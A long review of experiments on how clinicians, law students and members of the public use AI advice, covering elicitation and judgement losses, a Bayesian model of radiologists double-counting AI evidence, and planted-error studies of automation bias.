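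Comparing the three scores can reveal a gap but not its cause. Goh and colleagues suspected the doctors' prompting, an elicitation loss, because the researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts and gave the doctors no training. Alternatively, doctors may have seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it because it contradicted their first impression, which would be a judgement loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. The researchers saved the doctors' conversations with GPT-4 and used them to confirm that every doctor whose transcript survived had consulted it. Those transcripts could also help separate the two causes.

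The result is also three years old and covers one kind of medical task. In a sister trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, followed up the diagnosis result by testing a version of GPT-4 customised for working with doctors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. In those that also scored the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always beat it.

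### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause further in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

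The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The group that used its own methods did better than the people with a chatbot, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were worse at choosing the best course of action, which they did 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

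In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. About 26 percentage points of the gap between 94.9% and the users' scores were therefore elicitation loss, where no relevant condition appeared in the conversation. At least 34 more were judgement loss, where a relevant condition appeared but was missing from the user's final answer.

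This split is rough. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions when testing them alone, but a user might ask only whether to see a doctor, which gives the model no reason to name any. Some of the 26 points may therefore reflect a different question rather than missing facts. The judgement loss could be larger than 34 points, because some users may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

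Even so, a user who copied down every condition mentioned in the conversation would have scored between 66% and 73%, about twice what real users scored. Long lists do well on this measure because one relevant condition is enough. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users threw out right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

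Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other possibilities. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but only one was correctly told to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room and had little basis for judging that advice.

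The researchers then replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, but still 34 percentage points below the models that had received the whole scenario at once. Passing the facts through a conversation seems to reduce accuracy even when the patient is simulated. However, the simulation was a poor guide to human results, because simulated patients and real people identified relevant conditions in different scenarios.

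Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old when the trial appeared in February 2026. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but do not know whether users would benefit. The old models already scored 94.9% on naming conditions alone, without users, so more medical knowledge could add very little. A newer model would have to help in other ways, such as by asking for missing symptoms or making its best suggestion stand out.

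### Law students with an assistant that cites its evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, from a study of court work. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court may rule for the other side by default judgment, but it must first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant for this check. It reads the case files, indicates whether each requirement is met, and quotes the passages that support its answer, with links to the original pages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, and each student then reviewed 12 debt-collection cases with or without the assistant.

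The table gives the accuracy of the students, the assistant and the two together. For comparison, the last column gives the score someone would get by ticking "satisfied" every time, calculated from the number of defects in the cases.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Always "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
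| Evidence supports the balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Files include a contract or statement | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Files include a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

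Students with the assistant scored higher than either did alone on six of the seven requirements. The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven. The 2024 meta-analysis found an average loss of 0.54 in that situation, but there was no sign of a loss here. The pair's lead over the assistant was only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find it statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the students did not worsen the assistant's results than that they improved them.

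As the last column shows, these accuracy scores are a poor measure of whether a review catches defects. Only 89 of the 1,428 items contained a defect, so someone who approved everything unread would average 94% across the seven requirements, the same as students with the assistant. That person would miss every defect, including claims filed too late to be valid. The published rates imply that students with the assistant caught 75 of the 89 defects and students alone caught 67. False alarms fell by more, from about 143 to about 76. The referee's complaint about averages applies here, although the assistant helped with both kinds of error.

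The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some, including a few where unaided students got the answer right. The quotations probably helped them catch mistakes, because they could check a recommendation by looking at the highlighted line instead of searching a file of about 55 pages. Students with the assistant also spent 26% less time on each requirement.

The assistant also read the case files itself, so it gave the same recommendations with a student as it did alone. Unlike Bean and colleagues' participants, the students could not make the recommendations worse by forgetting to mention something, and only had to judge them. The two studies differ in too many other ways, including the training and the subject, to say how much of the better result came from this difference and how much from the ease of checking.

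## Experiments that record how doctors revise a judgement after seeing the AI's

Scoring a person and an AI together can show that the pair does worse than the AI alone, but not how the AI's answer affected the person's judgement. To measure that effect, researchers need the same person's judgement of the same case with and without the AI. Averages can hide many changes in individual decisions. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians changed 57% of their treatment decisions for lung cancer and 47% for liver cancer after seeing an AI's advice, yet most statistical tests showed no overall shift.

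In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tried to work out the rule people follow when they revise a judgement. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. They first issued the study as a working paper in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version.

### Four conditions and a two-week gap

The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Comparing the four resulting conditions makes it possible to measure the effect of each kind of information separately and of both together.

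The AI had no access to the clinical history, which can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely. Without one, cancer becomes more likely.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that gives a probability for each of 14 findings. For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

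Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same case twice. Their readings can be used to measure average effects, but not how a radiologist's view of a particular case changed. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This gap, called a wash-out period, was meant to let them forget their earlier readings. It seems to have worked, since their estimates moved towards an AI prediction that was on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. This design doesn't rely on forgetting, but a second look might change a reading even without an AI.

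Scoring the readings was difficult because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients they already suspect have a condition. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, Mount Sinai, to read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if their five probabilities averaged above 50%. The researchers call this the diagnostic standard, and "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with it.

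### Better than most radiologists, but no help on average

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists on AUC, the chance that the AI or a radiologist gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologists' readings with the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's lacked.

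Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it brought the radiologists no closer to the diagnostic standard. Without the AI or the clinical history, their probabilities were 0.226 away from the standard on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's predictions increased that distance by 0.003, which could easily be chance. Clinical history reduced it by 4%.

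The average effect was zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing the prediction brought radiologists closer to the standard. When the AI was uncertain, with a probability in the middle of the range, seeing the prediction took them further from the standard and led to more wrong decisions. The AI rarely gave a probability above 80%, so there is too little data to determine the effect of those predictions. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists when they were unsure and hurt them when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

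A person who combined information correctly would not become less accurate on average after seeing an uncertain prediction, because they could give it little or no weight. The radiologists must therefore have combined the AI's predictions with their own readings incorrectly.

### The updating model

Agarwal and colleagues describe the revision with an equation in log odds. The odds of a finding are its probability divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Taking logarithms is convenient because separate pieces of evidence then add up. If *p₀* is the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's prediction and *p₁* is the probability afterwards, the equation is:

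log[*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)] = *d* × log[*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)] + *b* × log *L*

*L* is the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely the AI is to give this score when the finding is present than when it is absent. If the AI gives a score to 20% of patients with the finding and 5% of those without it, *L* is 4. The weight *d* is how much the radiologist relies on their own reading, and *b* is how much they rely on the AI's. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine evidence, has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the right value of *L*.

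Real radiologists can depart from this in two ways, one of which is to get the weights wrong. In this model, automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger.

They can also use the wrong *L*. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI detects. The right *L* measures only what the AI's score adds, given how the case looks to the radiologist. Signal dependence neglect is the error of treating the score as independent evidence, as if it came from a different image, which counts the shared part twice.

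### Why double-counting can do harm

Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever she thinks a finding is more likely present than absent. From an X-ray, she puts the probability at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, so she would not recommend it. The AI then gives a score that, taken by itself, is four times as common in patients with the finding as in patients without it. She gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5, with *d* = 1), so she multiplies her odds by the square root of 4, which is 2. This raises her odds to 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%, so she recommends follow-up.

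Whether the AI has helped her depends on how much of its score was news.

| | AI's score is all new evidence | AI's score mostly repeats her reading |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate before | 40% | 40% |
| Correct multiplier for her odds | 4 | 1.25 |
| Correct estimate | 73% | 45% |
| Her estimate after | 57% | 57% |
| Effect on her decision | Changes it, rightly | Changes it, wrongly |

In the middle column, her only mistake is giving the AI too little weight, so her revised estimate falls between her first estimate and the correct one. This can leave a wrong decision unchanged, but it can't turn a right decision into a wrong one, because she crosses the 50% line only if the correct estimate has crossed it too. In the last column, she overshoots the correct estimate because she has counted the same shadow on the lung twice.

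Agarwal and colleagues prove both points in general. Underweighting the AI without double-counting never makes the expected result worse if *d* is exactly 1. With double-counting, the AI's advice does harm in some cases, whatever positive weights the doctor uses.

Double-counting can lead a radiologist to raise her estimate when she should lower it. The two main findings were present in about 15% of the cases, so an AI probability of 30% looks like mild evidence that a finding is present. But if the radiologist sees a dark shadow to which the AI would usually give 60% if the finding were real, then 30% should lower her estimate. If she treats it as new evidence for the finding, she will raise her estimate instead. The radiologists' average behaviour fits this account, since they raised their probabilities when the AI gave a figure between 20% and 60%, where correct updating would have lowered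 them.

The two errors partly offset each other. If the radiologist in the last column had given the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.5, she would have stopped at 49% and kept her original, correct decision. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that when double-counting makes AI advice harmful, some distrust of the AI can reduce the damage. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more without correcting the double-counting could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

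### How well the model fits

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. At that weight, a score that should multiply the odds by 4 would multiply them by only about 1.4. The version of the model with double-counting fitted the readings much better than two versions without it.

They also used the model to sort readings by the predicted effect of double-counting. The table shows how much the distance between radiologists' readings and the diagnostic standard changed when they saw the AI's prediction, so negative numbers are improvements.

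| Expected effect of double-counting | Share of readings | Observed change | Change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Radiologists' performance improved and worsened where the model predicts it would. Weighted by their shares, the three observed changes sum to almost zero, so the AI seemed to have no effect on average. If the radiologists had updated correctly, the distance would have fallen by about 0.08, roughly a third of the total.

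The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The estimates above use the radiologists' stated probabilities unadjusted. When the researchers first adjusted the unaided probabilities to match how often findings were present, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, which is hardly any neglect. The model with double-counting still fitted best. The weights also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI than without it.

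The equation may not describe how people think. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested a version of it on 377 Americans who estimated from photographs how likely people were to be over 21. After each first estimate, they saw an AI's judgement, which was only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". The log-odds rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in how people revised their estimates. A much simpler rule captured 91%. Under that rule, people who already agree with the AI don't change their estimate, and the rest move theirs 56% of the way to 50%. Someone who first put the chance of being over 21 at 10%, then saw "more likely over 21", would revise it to about 32%.

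The radiologists saw a percentage instead of a verdict, so the result may not carry over to them. But Kovach and colleagues note that when the AI gives a precise figure, their simple rule amounts to averaging one's own estimate with the AI's. If the AI put the probability of a finding at 40%, averaging would also raise the estimate of a radiologist who was rightly confident that the finding was absent. The harm from uncertain predictions could therefore occur even if no one believes that the two readings are independent. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on the psychology behind their estimates.

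People also seem to underuse AI for different reasons in different tasks. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring about this experiment and another with fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributed the fact-checkers' errors mostly to overconfidence in their own information, and the radiologists' underuse to neglect of the AI.

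### Who should read which case

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They chose the option with the lowest total cost, including the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. The choice could depend only on the AI's prediction, which costs almost nothing to obtain.

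For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI does best alone when it is confident, but radiologists do better than it when it is uncertain, which is also when its predictions mislead them. Where seeing a confident prediction improved the radiologists' readings, the AI alone was still more accurate, and seeing the prediction did not make the radiologists faster.

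The best division of cases made fewer costly errors than leaving every case to unaided radiologists, and saved about $4.90 of radiologist time per case. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI. The recommendation therefore depends on their errors, and better training could change it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists.

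The calculation treats one finding at a time, although a single X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. In a real hospital, they might work out that a case without an AI prediction was difficult for the AI, and read it differently.

### An old classifier and an imperfect standard

CheXpert dates from 2019 and works from small images of 320 by 320 pixels. A current system would probably be more accurate and could also read the clinical history. It's hard to say whether radiologists would gain more from it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, studied this question in a mathematical model of people who double-count. The answer depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

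- With little overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a better one helps.
- With high overlap, the AI's advice never helps, and the best arrangement goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

In all three cases the AI alone eventually does best if people don't get better at using it. This is a theoretical result that Amin and colleagues did not test on radiologists. It applies even less directly to chatbots, because they give reasons in words and can answer questions. Moehring told Krass that generative AI also lacks a natural benchmark for how people should update their judgements, so researchers would struggle to measure these errors in the same way.

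The choice of diagnostic standard affects the AI's ranking more than the finding that radiologists didn't benefit from its help. The AI beat 78% of radiologists when the expert panel set the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment, it beat only 43% or 48%, depending on whether those radiologists had seen the clinical history. On cases where the panel clearly leaned one way, it beat 61%. The other radiologists may share habits that make them a lenient standard for their colleagues, which would lower the AI's ranking. The lack of benefit held across the alternative standards, where the AI's average effect ranged from moving radiologists' judgements 0.006 closer to the standard to moving them 0.019 further away.

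Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists using a broader measure, yes-or-no accuracy on 15 findings. Accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so marking them absent is usually correct, which leaves little room for improvement. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate to begin with, or if their confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. Martin can't show that better self-knowledge caused the larger gains, but it is plausible, since people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the AI.

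The radiologists were also new to this particular tool. About 60% had used some AI for radiology before, and all of them saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions before starting, but that is much less experience than years of daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. Their habits changed with experience, but this doesn't show that their judgements became more accurate, because radiologists would reject fewer of the AI's findings whether they had learned its strengths or had stopped checking.

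### Doctors who changed their answers after GPT-4's advice

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would change their minds after reading advice from a language model. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, and whose father had had a heart attack in his early sixties. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see either a white man or a Black woman reading the same script, so that they could also test whether AI advice would worsen racial or gender bias.

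The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after receiving help from GPT-4. For two questions they read a reply the researchers had prepared, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The improvement was about the same in both groups, so the advice did not widen the difference between them.

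Much of the gain came from the question of what to do first with the patient. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department, which only 12% of the doctors chose initially. 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home and seen them again in a week.

These doctors used GPT-4's advice better than those in the earlier diagnosis trial, where access to it made no clear difference. One likely reason is that for half of the questions they were given a relevant answer and didn't have to prompt GPT-4 for it. They also had to commit to their own answer first, so any disagreement with GPT-4 was obvious. Even so, the doctors who saw the man still got about a third of the questions wrong after the advice. The article gives no score for GPT-4 alone, so we can't tell how much good advice they rejected.

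The trial has other weaknesses. It used a single case, and it had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, because the random assignment decided which patient the doctors saw, not whether they got advice. Some doctors might have corrected themselves without advice. GPT-4 also had an advantage in working from a written summary, which it needed because it could not read images at the time. The summary described a subtle abnormality in the patient's heart tracing that the doctors had to spot themselves, and some seem to have missed it. Goh, Bunning and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category was the same either way. If it did matter, GPT-4's advice gave those doctors new information, which is when Agarwal and colleagues' model predicts that advice will help.

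The benefit also depended on the advice being good. When the researchers put the same case to GPT-4 again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the wrong answer that most of the doctors had given at first. A doctor who had chosen the stress test could have taken this recommendation as independent confirmation.

A study in which the AI is always right can't show how doctors respond to its errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency doctors who had missed a subtle collapsed lung ordered a scan in about two thirds of cases after an AI alert, but every AI output in the study was correct. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers deliberately gave mammogram readers false suggestions.

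## Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong advice

An AI's mistakes are often on difficult cases that a doctor might have got wrong anyway. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the AI also missed, researchers can't tell from her reading alone whether the AI misled her. In a planted-error experiment, researchers write or alter the advice themselves, so they know which advice is wrong and can decide at random which doctors see it. If doctors who get wrong advice on a case do worse than doctors who get right advice on the same case, the advice must be the cause.

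Planting errors also gives researchers enough mistakes to study, since a tool that errs on 5% of cases would make only two or three in 50. It lets them measure the chance that a user accepts a wrong answer, which is *f* in the formula for the assisted score.

Measuring how much wrong advice lowers doctors' accuracy requires a comparison with doctors who get no advice. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 40 percentage points, but the difference between right and wrong advice is 60 points. The two best-known experiments with doctors have no group working without advice, so they measure only the larger difference.

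### A mock AI for reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that describes breast images and helps determine the next steps in care. They believed they were using an AI system, but it was a mock-up. Pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show a screen that seemed to load and evaluate each image before displaying a heatmap.

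The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The last column of the table shows the score each group would get on those 40, calculated from the published rates.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
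| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Copying every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy fell steeply in every group when the suggestion was wrong, though less among the most experienced radiologists. The inexperienced ones were also more easily swayed than the others by false suggestions that were too high on the scale, which would make a finding look more suspicious than it was.

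The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers has made this experiment a standard example of overreliance. But these readers also rejected about a fifth of the AI's right suggestions. At those rates, over the 40 mammograms they would have rejected nearly six right suggestions and corrected only two or three of the 12 wrong ones. They would have scored higher by copying the AI every time, even though it was wrong on 30% of the mammograms. Some of the rejections may reflect ordinary disagreement about neighbouring categories, but the experiment had no unaided group that would have shown this.

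### What doctors do without the advice

Other experiments do have a baseline. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights and Factors to Prevent the Passive*, a pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. On everyday cases, right advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and the share of correct treatment plans fell by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by nearly six points after the wrong advice, even though their diagnoses had become less accurate.

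The 2026 experiment in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* used real mistakes made by a commercial mammography system. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI. All of them did the AI-assisted reading second, but practice should have helped them find more cancers.

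The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without the AI. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. The AI then flagged three areas, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and only two readers still marked one. The low scores may have reassured the others. A false alarm also gives readers a specific spot to inspect and dismiss, whereas they have no such mark to check when the AI misses a cancer.

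False alarms from AI mislead some readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called brain scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

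A baseline without visible advice matters most when the errors are the AI's own rather than planted by researchers. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random. When its leading diagnosis was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see its suggestions and in 19 of 47 (40%) where they couldn't.

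The 57% alone overstates the assistant's effect, because most of the agreement would probably have occurred without it. The 17-point difference could even be due to chance. Researchers can avoid this overlap with doctors' own mistakes by planting errors in cases that doctors would normally get right, but each planted error may then do more damage than a typical real one.

### Trained doctors and ChatGPT

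The radiologists had no particular training in the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, covering what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

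The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes a marking scheme that gives points for reasoning as well as for the final diagnosis, much like the one in the trial of American doctors with GPT-4. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. The loss was probably larger still among doctors who read the recommendations, since the errors could not mislead doctors who didn't read them.

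Both groups had ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure how far the wrong advice pushed doctors below their normal performance. Part of the difference comes from help that only the first group got. Doctors who noticed an error may also have stopped using ChatGPT's good advice on the other cases, and this underreliance would lower their scores too.

The trial doesn't show that training is useless. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. They might have lost 25 points without it. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested adding a prompt for doctors to scrutinise the advice.

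### Whether the effect has anything to do with automation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply to the trial that its result is the ordinary effect of bad information on clinical reasoning. In their view, doctors tend to reason worse when they start from a wrong suggestion, whatever its source, and the trial gives no evidence that doctors are especially prone to defer to machines.

Older non-AI experiments support these findings. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012), Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues gave 38 Dutch trainee doctors eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and 75 seconds to agree or disagree. The trainees accepted 80% of the right diagnoses and 52% of the wrong ones. In a pilot test without suggestions, similar doctors had found the two sets of cases about equally difficult.

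A group that gets no advice would show how much harm the wrong advice does, but not whether doctors follow it more often because it comes from an AI. To test that, researchers would have to give another group the same wrong recommendations, word for word, and attribute them to a human colleague. If doctors followed them just as often, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If doctors followed them more often when they were attributed to ChatGPT, something about automation would be adding to the effect.

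Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 doctors chest X-rays along with advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. The radiologists among the doctors rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not affect their diagnoses.

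The label may matter in other circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study with the same materials, gave doctors only correct advice and found that they were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. Neither experiment used the long written reasoning that a chatbot produces, so the comparison still needs to be repeated with recommendations like those in the Pakistani trial.

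The reply also needs a qualification, because bad information doesn't always do harm. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (2022), Staal, Speelman, Zwaan and colleagues gave medical interns referral letters with a right diagnosis, a wrong one or none. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 0.57 out of 1 with a right diagnosis, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none, differences that could easily be chance. Suggestions of either kind reduced the number of alternatives they considered. The study was small, with only two letters of each kind per intern. Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors may reason more deliberately and so notice when a case doesn't fit the suggestion.

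On this evidence, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right about the cause. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT is still wrong, even if a colleague could have misled them equally well. But if the source of a suggestion hardly matters, doctors need practice in checking suggestions of any kind, and warnings about AI in particular may do little.

### Doctors who saw evidence against the AI

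In the experiments described so far, doctors had to catch errors with their own knowledge or, in the Pakistani trial, with the help of reference sources. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors data that contradicted the AI. The 223 participants in the final analysis came from an online survey platform and said they were practising doctors. Each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctors decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

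The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whichever label they had. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the right answer was 50 for both. The immediate harm was to patients with the low-sensitivity label, who often went without a drug that would have helped them.

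The doctors' own choices made the label look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare recovery among only the treated patients in each group. Feedback worked much better in the experiment with consistently wrong AI advisers, where people stopped following bad hints. But people in that experiment learned whether an answer was right, while one patient's recovery is very weak evidence of whether a label is right.

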